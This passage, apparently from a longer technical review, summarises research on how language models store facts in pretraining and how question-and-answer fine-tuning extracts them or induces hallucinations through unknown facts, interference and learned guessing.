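Perhaps a model has to learn a general method for storing facts under a name, and once it has learned this method from the celebrities, it can use it for everyone. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits this idea in *How do language models learn facts?*. On an artificial fact-recall task, their models stopped improving for a while before learning precise facts, and formed the attention circuits that support recall during this plateau. These circuits are parts of the network that move information between positions in the text, such as from a name to the place where the model needs a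 fact about that person.

The celebrities' biographies have to resemble other people's biographies to help the model answer questions about those people. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books, the model's English improved, but it still struggled to answer questions about the other people. The benefit was also smaller when the celebrities' biographies were shuffled and everyone else's had a fixed order. Many articles about famous footballers may therefore help a model answer questions about a lesser-known one, but they could be little help with a fact from an unusual kind of document.

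The 9.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often this failure occurs in models trained on web data, which includes both people with many biographies and people with only one.

### Models that have already read the web

Allen-Zhu and Li's models were pretrained only on the biographies. Ordinary pretraining text contains names, questions and answers in many forms, and a model trained on it might store a new biography in a way that makes the facts easier to extract.

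Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, using Llama-3.2 3B, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen-3 4B. They trained each model on one biography for each of 10,000 invented people and on questions about 5,000 of them. On questions about the other 5,000, models trained on the biographies and questions together scored over 38 points higher than models trained on the biographies before the questions, although both had memorised the biographies. So ordinary pretraining doesn't remove the problem, at least for facts that a model learns afterwards from a single fixed text.

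Their probes on Llama-3.2 suggest the same cause as before. They trained one classifier to predict a person's job from the whole preceding biography, and another to predict it from just the name and the opening of the sentence about the job. For the model with mixed training, the second classifier was 81.6% as accurate as the first. For the other model, it was only 47.8% as accurate, so that model relied much more on the earlier sentences.

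*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) seems at first to contradict this. Wu, Das and colleagues made pretrained models memorise invented facts in one fixed form, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token standing for "mother". They used 100 facts for each of five relations and trained the models on the full set 20 times. They then fine-tuned the models on a real question, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for 50 of the facts in each relation.

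After one pass through those questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average probability for the correct answer on the held-out facts rose from 0.18 to 0.79. For facts about authors, training on a single question and answer, repeated eight times, was enough for the model to answer every question in that wording correctly. More repetition in the first stage also made the second stage work better. Fine-tuning on 50 of the author facts gave 38% accuracy after 3 first-stage passes through the facts and 100% after 20. Eight models from four families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all improved after the question training.

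The two sets of results are compatible because in Wu and colleagues' facts, only [X] came between the name and the answer, so the model had only the name to identify the person. Their facts resemble the birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, which was the easiest attribute to extract. Repetition by itself doesn't seem to make a fact inaccessible. A fact becomes hard to extract when the repeated text contains other facts that predict it just as well as the name does.

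This doesn't explain why Wu and colleagues' models scored so far above the 33% that Allen-Zhu and Li found for birth dates. Ordinary pretraining may have helped, since the models had already learned what "mother" means and how people ask about one. They also had only 500 facts to learn, compared with 600,000 in the biographies.

### Does rewording help at the scale of the web?

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers use a small model to rewrite rare but important documents before pretraining. But their evidence comes from templates and short biographies, and the results of later experiments with richer documents are less simple.

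In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo-2 models on 36 recent documents: computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating a document with cycling through the original and nine paraphrases, keeping the total amount of text the same. The benefit of paraphrasing depended on the batch size, which is the number of text sequences the model processes before each change to its weights. With small batches, paraphrases helped models with 7 billion or more parameters learn facts. With a batch size of 256, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models learned facts slightly better from repetition.

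Lee and colleagues use this to explain a conflict in earlier research. Allen-Zhu and Li trained with a batch size of 96 and found that varied text helped, while Chang and colleagues (2024) used 2,048 and found that paraphrases made factual learning worse. But batch size may not be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues suggest that the additional general web text in their larger batches weakened the effect of the paraphrases, but Allen-Zhu and Li's batches contained only biographies.

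The tests also measured different things. Lee and colleagues had their models complete statements or choose among listed answers, and did not fine-tune them on questions and answers about the new facts. A paraphrase could therefore make a fact easier to extract later even if it barely improved these scores.

Larger changes to the text worked better than paraphrases. Lee and colleagues had another model rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed pretraining OLMo-2 7B from an earlier checkpoint, with its original data and a batch size of 1,024. The table gives its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents.

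| Text added during training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| The original document, repeated | 37.2 |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5 |
| The original, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3 |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3 |

The gains are modest, and this run lasted only 100 training steps. The gains don't seem to come just from including questions, because blogs, textbooks and questions worked about equally well in a separate comparison. Lee and colleagues also found that stronger rewriting models did not produce more useful text, which supports Allen-Zhu and Li's advice that a small model is enough.

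Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to real pretraining in *Hubble*. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, and inserted invented biographies between 1 and 256 times each. With only 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing detail almost perfectly when the prompt contained most of the biography, but it was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the name, as in "Dora Sloan is an alumni of". Evidently, even a model trained on a lot of other text can still depend on the sentences around a fact to recall it.

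Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. For biographies that appeared many times, the 8-billion-parameter model then recalled more from the name alone. The effect is in the same direction as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, although this model was more than sixty times larger and the inserted text made up less than 0.1% of its training data. The experiment shows that varied text strengthens the link from a name to a fact. It doesn't show how many more questions the model could learn to answer, because the prompts were unfinished statements and the models had no QA fine-tuning.

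## How question-and-answer training connects to stored facts

When a model trains on a question about one film's director, it can get better at naming the directors of other films. The training answer contains nothing about those films, so the training must change how the model handles something all the questions share. Two theoretical studies of a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the network behind most language models, trace the effect to the question format. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) concludes that the question-and-answer (QA) data has to cover enough of the phrasings that stated the facts in pretraining. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) concludes that the effect depends on how strongly the model has stored the facts in the QA data.

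### How the question format replaces a phrase

In Xu and Chen's theory, each pretraining sentence states one fact, such as "Atlantic was helmed by Ewald André Dupont". The film is the subject, "was helmed by" is the relation phrase and the director is the answer. Each is a single token. Other sentences express the same relation with different phrases, such as "was directed by". A question consists of the subject and a format token, which stands for wording like "Who was the director of" and never occurs in pretraining.

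In pretraining, the model learns that a relation phrase follows the subject and that the answer follows the phrase. It also learns a direct link from the subject to the answer. The format token has no learned effect at first, so the model's response to a question depends on the subject alone. If the subject is a film, both its relation phrases and its director get high scores. When a relation phrase such as "was helmed by" scores highest, the model outputs that phrase instead of answering.

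Fine-tuning lowers the scores of relation phrases when the format token is present. Every question contains that token, so training on a question about *Atlantic* makes "was helmed by" a less likely response to a question about any film. The answer, which still depends on the film, then scores highest, so the model gives it directly instead of producing a relation phrase first. Xu and Chen call the format a "trigger" for stored relation features, but in their proof it works mainly by suppressing the phrases.

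Wu and colleagues' experiment with invented facts resembles the simplest case of this theory, because all the facts in a relation shared one phrase, the meaningless token [X]. Training on one fact should therefore be enough. It was enough for the author facts, and the model also answered about 75% of the questions in ten other wordings. In a related run on all five relations, Wu and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of prompts ending in [X] with those of questions. After the question training, the similarity between the [X] prompts and questions in new wordings rose from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 is the maximum, while the similarity between the [X] prompts and unrelated prompts stayed at 0.50.

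When Wu and colleagues left out [X] and had the model memorise only names and answers, question training no longer helped with other facts. Suppression can't explain this because there was no phrase to suppress. In a real pretrained model, the question may also take over the phrase's link to the answer.

### Covering the phrasings

Three numbers determine whether extraction works in Xu and Chen's theory: the number of facts in the QA data (N), the number of phrasings in which pretraining stated each of them (K), and the total number of phrasings in use for the relation (R). A training fact covers only its own phrasings. If NK is small compared with R, most phrasings remain uncovered, and the model fails on many held-out facts that it has stored. If N is large enough compared with R, the share of held-out questions that the model gets wrong is at most

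R × exp(−NK² / 2R²).

The facts held out of question-and-answer training can include some that the model saw in only one phrasing. This matches Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that training on questions about well-documented people helped a model answer questions about people who had a single biography.

To illustrate the condition with numbers that are not from the paper, suppose 1,000 phrasings are in use and each training fact appeared in five of them, chosen at random. The probability that a fact did not appear in a given phrasing is 0.995, so the probability that none of N facts appeared in it is 0.995^N.

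| Training facts | Phrasings covered | Held-out facts with all five phrasings covered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 1% |
| 500 | 92% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 97% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column starts so low because, in the proof, a single uncovered phrasing is enough to displace the answer.

The formal bound is far more conservative than these draws. With the same R and K, it guarantees nothing until N reaches about 550,000, partly because the proof requires each phrasing to appear at least half as often as expected. The bound is useful for showing the direction in which each number changes the result, but not for choosing the size of a dataset.

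The covering condition also can't explain why extraction failed for Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies. The QA data covered each of the roughly 50 sentence templates per attribute many times, so the formula would allow an error rate of only about 0.2%, far below the model's. The model failed because it linked the answers to other facts in the biographies, and the theory omits this cause because its sentences contain no other facts. Xu and Chen present their result as an explanation of why knowledge augmentation works, but it can be only part of the explanation.

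### Tests on generated data and PopQA

Xu and Chen tested the predictions on generated sentences, using their one-layer model and a 12-layer GPT-2. In both models, accuracy on held-out facts rose with N and K and fell as R grew. The drop as R grew is the most distinctive result, because a simpler theory could also predict that more training data and better-documented facts would help.

These accuracies come from the best stopping point, since accuracy can fall if fine-tuning goes on too long. The theory suggests this happens because, after enough steps, the format token becomes linked to the training answers, and the model may start giving those answers regardless of the subject.

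They also ran two tests with PopQA, a set of questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. In the first, they trained GPT-2 from scratch on sentences about films and then on questions about some of the directors. Exact-match accuracy on the other films rose with the number of questions and with the number of phrasings per film. But each extra phrasing seems to have added a sentence about the film to every pass through the data, so repetition could explain part of the gain.

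The second test fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had already pretrained, on questions about capitals. Accuracy was 26.4% after fine-tuning on places with many Wikipedia page views and 20.9% after fine-tuning on places with few. Xu and Chen take this as support for their theory. But page views don't measure how many phrasings a fact appeared in, and the result would be just as likely if the model had stored the popular facts more strongly.

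### Why low-rank fine-tuning can be enough

LoRA can change a weight matrix in only a few independent directions, yet it often works about as well as full fine-tuning. Xu and Chen's analysis offers a reason. Every training question contains the format token, so the changes associated with that token add up, while each subject appears in only one question. For the scores of the relation phrases, the change for the format token is roughly N/R times as large as the change for any one subject.

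When N is much larger than R, the shared change dominates, and a matrix of rank 1, the lowest possible, can express most of the total change. Teaching new facts would instead require a separate change for each subject.

The proof requires much more data for low-rank fine-tuning, with N growing with the square of R. Xu and Chen suspect that this requirement comes from the method of proof. In a comparison with 30 phrasings, accuracy with both methods rose from about 20% with the smallest training set to 100% with 40 examples, and never differed between them by more than one percentage point. Their low-rank method differs slightly from LoRA because it limits the rank of each training step, not of the whole correction.

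Results from larger models support the same conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues tried both methods on models with 7 billion parameters, and LoRA did better on the validation data in every experiment. But LoRA can only use links that already exist, which would explain why it barely helped with the biographies.

### What the proof leaves out

Xu and Chen made several simplifications so that they could follow the training mathematically:

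- The model has one layer and no information about word order, and part of it stays fixed during training.
- All tokens have orthogonal embeddings, meaning that the vectors representing them have nothing in common. Learning about "was directed by" therefore reveals nothing about "was helmed by".
- The embeddings must be very long. Other things being equal, their length has to grow with roughly the cube of the number of facts. GPT-2's have 768 entries.
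- There is only one relation, so a question never has to specify whether it is about a film's director or its composer.

The second simplification probably makes extraction look harder than it is. Real models tend to represent similar phrases in similar ways, so a question that covers one phrase may partly cover many others. That could be why 60 examples were enough in *60 Data Points*, with only five per topic.

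Xu and Chen expect the analysis to extend to several relations, but they don't prove it. Their experiments also don't show that a model pretrained on web text fails because of phrasings its training didn't cover. They describe the failure as a form of hallucination, but the wrong output in their proof is a relation phrase, not a false answer. This looks more like a base model continuing the text when it should answer.

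### How strongly a model stores a fact

Ghosal and colleagues examine a failure that produces false answers. When asked for a person's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about the person or give a common occupation such as "actor". Which it does depends on attention, the operation that sets how much each token in the prompt contributes to the output. In their one-layer model, each possible answer gets one score from the name and another from the question, and attention sets the weight of each score.

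A fact's salience is the strength of the link from its subject to the correct answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the question alone gives "actor" a score of 3 and "sculptor" a score of 1. A famous sculptor's name adds 10 to the score for "sculptor", an obscure sculptor's name adds 3, and neither name adds anything to the score for "actor".

| Attention on the name | Famous sculptor: "sculptor" / "actor" | Obscure sculptor: "sculptor" / "actor" |
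|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 / 1.5 | 2.0 / 1.5 |
| 20% | 2.8 / 2.4 | 1.4 / 2.4 |

With less attention on the name, the model still gets the famous sculptor right but calls the obscure one an actor. The obscure sculptor's occupation is still stored in the weights, linked to the name as strongly as before.

Fine-tuning shifts attention towards whichever token better predicts the training answer. For a weakly stored fact, that may be the question rather than the subject's name, because the name contributes so little to the prediction. The shift affects all questions of the same type, including those about facts the model could otherwise recall. Training on strongly stored facts moves attention back to the subject's name. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a fact's salience (how strongly it is stored) grows at least in proportion to how often the fact appears in pretraining,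 so they use popularity as a stand-in for salience in larger models.

The first test used an artificial language with a few very common subjects and many rare ones. Every fact in the QA data had appeared in pretraining, but fine-tuning on the most popular facts still gave about 10 points higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the least popular ones. The gap shrank with longer pretraining, presumably because the model had stored even the rare facts well.

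### Training on popular and obscure facts

To test this in a real model, Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets from PopQA questions about countries, sports and occupations. In both sets, the correct answer was always "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One set covered popular subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other obscure ones. The test used only questions with other answers, so a model that repeated its training answers would have scored zero.

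Llama-2-7B scored 20.1% with no fine-tuning, 44.5% after training on the popular set and 37.4% after training on the obscure set. The rise to 44.5% is strong evidence of extraction, because the training included neither the test facts nor their answers. The model may still have guessed some countries from names, and putting a few examples in the prompt without fine-tuning might have produced part of the gain. Training on the obscure set also raised the score by 17.3 points, so "harmful" here only means less helpful than training on the popular set.

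The two training sets gave similar results on the most popular fifth of the test questions, but the obscure set fell further behind as the test included less popular questions. If the models had done best on questions like those in training, the obscure set should have had the advantage on the less popular ones. The result fits the theory, in which recall of weakly stored facts declines first when attention moves away from the subject.

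The gap was similar on broader sets of questions. Training on the more popular half of the data beat training on the less popular half by about 6 points on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. Ghosal and colleagues ranked history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, by how well the base model predicted the answers. Llama-2-7B scored 61.4% after training on the better-predicted half, 55.6% after the other half and 58.8% after the full set.

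After training on obscure facts, Llama also attended less to the subject in all but the first few layers. That is a correlation, but Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the cause more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts it had never seen, an extreme case of weak storage, and its accuracy on other facts fell along with its attention to names. When they added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original values, the model lost much less accuracy. On real-world questions, the penalty improved accuracy even though attention to the subject fell further. Changes in attention seem to cause some of the errors, but attention to the name doesn't fully measure those changes.

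### Choosing question-and-answer examples

Both theories favour QA examples about well-known facts. The PopQA results can't separate them, because popular subjects probably appear both more often and in more phrasings. They do make different predictions about other choices:

| Change to the QA examples | If covering phrasings matters | If strength of storage matters |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with more phrasings but the same number of mentions | Better | No change |
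| Facts with more mentions but the same phrasings | No change | Better |
| Obscure facts added to well-known ones | No worse, and better if they cover new phrasings | Possibly worse |

The experiments on real models don't isolate either of the first two changes. On the third, the MMLU result favours Ghosal and colleagues, since adding the less familiar half lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. But on PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on the best subset of popular facts only matched or slightly beat training on the full set. The fall in accuracy as R increases supports the covering theory, but so far only on generated data. The two mechanisms could operate together.

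Developers may not need to select examples very carefully. In Ghosal and colleagues' experiments, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the half with the most popular facts, apparently because the well-known facts in the random half offset the damage from the obscure ones. The order of the examples may matter too. Dang and colleagues found that a small share of known facts helped more at the end of training than when mixed in with the unknown ones. The covering condition doesn't predict this, because order doesn't affect which phrasings the examples cover.

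The *60 Data Points* results only partly fit Ghosal and colleagues' theory. The theory predicts that well-known examples help most with weakly stored facts. But Qwen-2-7B did better on level-1 facts after training on level-0 facts than after training on level-3 facts, perhaps because some of its guesses were right.

The mix of answers in the QA data also matters. Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran (2023), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models*, found that fine-tuned models gave rare answers too often if they had appeared in the training set, and common answers too rarely if they had not appeared there enough. Beyond a certain point, this harm outweighed the benefit of fine-tuning. A training set of well-known facts could therefore still work badly if its answers don't represent the range of possible answers well.

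## How known and unknown facts in the training set change the result

People who write QA data usually can't tell which answers a model has already stored, so some of their examples will contain facts that are new to it. These examples do little harm at first, because the model is slow to learn them. If training continues until the model has memorised them, it starts giving wrong answers to other questions that it could answer before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

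### Sorting facts by what the model can already answer

Gekhman and colleagues used questions from EntityQuestions and PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They asked the model each question with ten different few-shot prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's greedy answer and 16 random samples, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the facts into four classes:

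| Class | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer correct with all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer correct with some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never correct, but at least one sample correct | 17% |
| Unknown | No correct answer in 170 attempts | 36% |

This sorting provides a few-shot baseline, which *60 Data Points* lacks. With greedy decoding, the base model always answered weakly known and unknown questions incorrectly, so every one the fine-tuned model gets right is an improvement over those few-shot prompts.

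Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 6,000 questions covering 12 kinds of fact and tested it on held-out facts of the same kinds. They grouped the facts by how well the model already knew them and trained on one group at a time. The best resulting model correctly answered only 17.2% of the weakly known questions, and none correctly answered more than 3.2% of the unknown ones. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses, since one weakly known question asks for the occupation of a man who is a journalist, a common occupation. QA training seems mainly to help a model reliably answer questions it could already answer with the right prompt.

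### Unknown facts do their damage late

Gekhman and colleagues then varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size the same. They compared early stopping, which ended training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, with training for 50 passes, by which time the model could reproduce every training answer.

Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose, whether training stopped early or ran for 50 passes. But a set with more unknown facts also has fewer known ones, so Gekhman and colleagues repeated the training with the unknown facts removed. With early stopping, removing them made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the models trained with unknown facts were less accurate than those trained without them, and the gap grew with the share of unknown facts.

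The stopping point matters because the model learns unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the known training examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The next table compares the two stopping points for training sets of the same size.

| Training facts | All test facts, early stopping (%) | All test facts, 50 passes (%) | Highly known test facts, early stopping (%) | Highly known test facts, 50 passes (%) |
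|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

A model trained only on unknown facts could still answer 95.6% of the highly known questions if training stopped early. After 50 passes through the training set, it could answer only 55.8%.

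Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear equation fitted to the results after each pass:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a fraction of the whole training set. Learning an unknown example therefore lowers accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raises it. The equation explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. For seven kinds of fact that were not in the training set, the effects were smaller but had the same signs (+3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for unknown ones). Learning new facts about where places are can therefore make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

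The equation alone can't establish the cause, because the model learns most of the unknown examples late in training, when other things may also have changed. The runs on known facts alone are better evidence, since 50 passes through those facts did little harm.

### Newer models and a remedy

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested them on other highly known facts. Qwen 2.5-1.5B reached 93% on the test within two passes through the training data, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, it finished at 95.8%. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, fell to about 85%, compared with 95–97% without the unknown facts.

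Facts that the model knew less well suffered more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maybe-known facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

The remedy that Kaplan and colleagues propose is self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model limits how far its answers can change:

1. Train the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learns to answer questions.
2. Save a frozen copy of it.
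3. Continue training on all 16,000 facts, with a penalty whenever the model's probabilities for the next token move away from the frozen copy's.

With this penalty, the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary training. Its accuracy on the held-out facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak, while ordinary training ended at 78.0%, about 15 points below. LoRA and penalties on weight changes helped much less, with final accuracies between 80% and 84%.

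Self-distillation also helped on ordinary instruction data. The base model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, correctly answered 82.0% of held-out factual questions. After training on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it scored 79.5% with the standard method and 85.2% with self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so the two methods differ by 13 answers.

### Facts the model already half knows

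Facts that a model gets wrong can differ in how new they are to it. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 medical terms and their codes in the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of symptoms. The code for ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. Before training, the model's greedy answer was correct for only 22 terms. They also randomly sampled 50 answers for each term and counted the model as having "latent knowledge" of the term if at least one was correct.

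The model learned these terms in 2.9 passes on average, compared with 11.4 for the rest. By the twentieth pass, it had learned 98.4% of them and 69.7% of the others. Terms that the model got right in at least 10% of samples took about one pass. Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi controlled for how often the terms and codes appeared in the medical literature, since common terms might be easier to learn anyway.

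Random guessing is unlikely to explain many of the correct samples. The vocabulary has 18,961 terms, so 50 random picks from its codes would include the correct code for about 2 of the 800 terms.

These results make it harder to distinguish extracting a fact from teaching it. All 800 codes were in the training data, so by the usual definition the model was learning them. But if the model already gave the right code in one sample out of ten, training may have needed only to make an existing answer more probable. The 69.7% are clearer examples of teaching, although some of those codes may also have been weakly stored in the weights.

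Whether a fact counts as unknown also depends on the number of samples. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time and the samples are independent, 50 samples have a 39% chance of including it, and 170 have an 82% chance. So the same fact could easily be "unknown" in one study and "weakly known" in another.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also looked for extraction in the strict sense, using codes from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for genes. They trained the model on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others that it had got wrong. It gave the right code for 22 of these at some point in the 20 training passes, mostly for terms with latent knowledge. Training also caused errors on 24 of the 43 codes that the model had known at the start. Both counts are on the high side because they include any term whose answer changed after even one pass. Losses were much less common among terms in the training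 set.

### Learned guessing or damaged facts?

The errors that follow training on unknown facts have two main explanations. The model may learn to guess, because each unknown example rewards it for giving an answer it has no basis for. Learning new facts may also change weights that the model uses to recall old ones.

The best evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model how to guess comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and varied only the answers to the unfamiliar ones. When those answers were always B or C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions shifted towards B and C. When the answers were spread evenly over A to D, its predictions spread out too. In both cases, it still favoured the correct answer on familiar questions.

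They found the same with quiz questions. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that reply more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they instead assigned the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen training questions, the model's refusals no longer depended on how familiar the test question was.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a similar effect in longer answers. They trained Qwen3-4B on general instruction data in which the base model knew all, half or none of the factual claims, and kept the number of refusals the same. They then asked for biographies of 500 people.

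| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals out of 500 | Claims supported by Wikipedia (%) | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8 | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5 | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1 | 3,680 |

The model trained only on known claims was more accurate largely because it refused to write about many of the people it would have got wrong. It also stated fewer correct facts in total. Accuracy barely changed when the share of known claims in the training set fell from 50% to 0%, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a steady decline with short answers.

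PaLM 2-S lost many highly known facts, which it had recalled correctly with every prompt. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this happens because new facts interfere with stored facts about similar things. Learned guessing doesn't easily explain the loss, though it does explain what a model does when it has no answer.

To test this, they taught Qwen 2.5-1.5B which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena". Others had random labels, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A third group had partly realistic names, with one or two parts replaced by random characters. The table shows how learning 10,000 such facts affected accuracy for real places.

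| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the base model (maximum 1) | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

With a million facts, the model lost 39 points when the facts used realistic names and at most 4 when they used random labels, although it had learned all the new facts in both cases. A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain the loss.

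Kaplan and colleagues also take the result as evidence against learned guessing, because the model saw the same number of unknown facts with each type of name. That doesn't quite follow, since a model could learn to guess about places with names like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without guessing about Milan, just as Kang and colleagues' model guessed only on certain kinds of question.

Another of their experiments, which trained only the attention layers, separates the two explanations better. Training still rewarded the model for answering unknown examples without a basis, but the model learned just 1% of them, and its accuracy on held-out known facts stayed at 93.1%. Training on unknown examples therefore isn't enough to reduce accuracy if the model doesn't learn them. This may not hold for larger models, for which the appendix reports that training all the attention weights was not enough to prevent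 forgetting.

Kaplan and colleagues also give a mathematical account of the interference. In their model, learning a new fact changes the answer scores for an old one in proportion to the overlap between the internal representations of the two names. The total disturbance depends on

S = M × (average squared overlap),

where M is the number of new facts. The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance is larger than the lead its correct answer had over the alternatives. This would explain why maybe-known facts suffer most, since their lead is small.

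The formula predicts the right direction, but it gives the wrong result if we use the similarities in the table as the overlap. S would be at least 200,000 for a million random labels, but it can't exceed 10,000 for 10,000 realistic names, because the maximum similarity is 1. The formula therefore predicts that the random labels would do far more damage, but they did less. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all names and doesn't affect recall. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative.

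An earlier paper, *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024), also found interference from similar material. When fully fine-tuned models made factual errors, the wrong words often came from training examples about similar concepts. This was less common with LoRA. When Dang and colleagues trained a model on a reasoning task with unknown facts, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on tasks with similar wording and by 6 to 7 points on tasks with different wording. Whether the tasks had the same meaning made little difference.

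### Lost facts may still be stored

A model that can no longer answer a question may still have the fact in its weights. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on its first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a second task. The researchers retrained the model on half of the original data, tested it on the other half, and concluded that it had not lost the knowledge. This is the same method as QA extraction, applied to apparently forgotten facts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score can't show whether knowledge has been erased or hidden.

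Much of the accuracy lost from training on unknown facts seems to be recoverable. Dang and colleagues found that when known facts made up the last fifth of the training data, accuracy on other facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Accuracy also recovered on kinds of fact that the final examples didn't cover, so the model wasn't just relearning the answers.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on facts about new invented people, its recall of the people it had learned about earlier collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The model's attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network without attention behaved similarly, so they concluded that the training had corrupted facts stored in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Mixing in data about the old people only partly prevented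 the loss.

Attention fell in Dang and colleagues' experiments but not in Zucchet and colleagues', possibly because the latter used the same biography format throughout, so their model never had to adapt to questions. Fine-tuning may be able to cause both kinds of damage. Kaplan and colleagues also accept that some of the forgetting they measured could be a failure of recall.

### Building a training set for extraction

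The best training examples for extraction are "maybe-known" facts, which the base model gets right with some prompts but not others. Gekhman and colleagues found that training on maybe-known facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other maybe-known facts, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known ones, and accuracy on highly known facts fell hardly at all. Ye and colleagues also got some of their best results by training on facts that the model completed correctly most, but not all, of the time.

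Training a model on only the best-known facts can make weakly known ones harder for it to recall. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, this training cut accuracy on weakly known facts from about 16% to 5%.

The training set should include some known facts for each type of question. Dang and colleagues found that a small number of unknown examples did much more harm when the set contained no known examples of the same type.

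Sorting facts by how well the model knows them takes a lot of computation, because Gekhman and colleagues' method generates 170 answers per fact. Sorting may be unnecessary with early stopping, since training on the natural mix of facts gave about the same accuracy as training on the maybe-known set (43.5% and 43.6%). A large training set doesn't seem critical either. Removing the unknown half of a 6,000-example set barely changed accuracy, and Ye and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples.

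Another option is to replace the answers to unknown examples with "I don't know", but this suits an assistant better than a test of what a model has stored. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with half the facts unknown, this change raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%. But the model then answered only 58.7% of the questions, so the share of all questions it got right fell to about 36%.

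There is no standard number of passes. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment and after 1 or 2 in Kaplan and colleagues'. Accuracy on held-out facts that are not used in the final test should determine when to stop. These should include maybe-known facts, because accuracy on them can fall the most if training goes on too long. Rising accuracy on the unknown training examples is another warning, since it means the model has begun to memorise new answers.

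## Question-and-answer data inside pretraining

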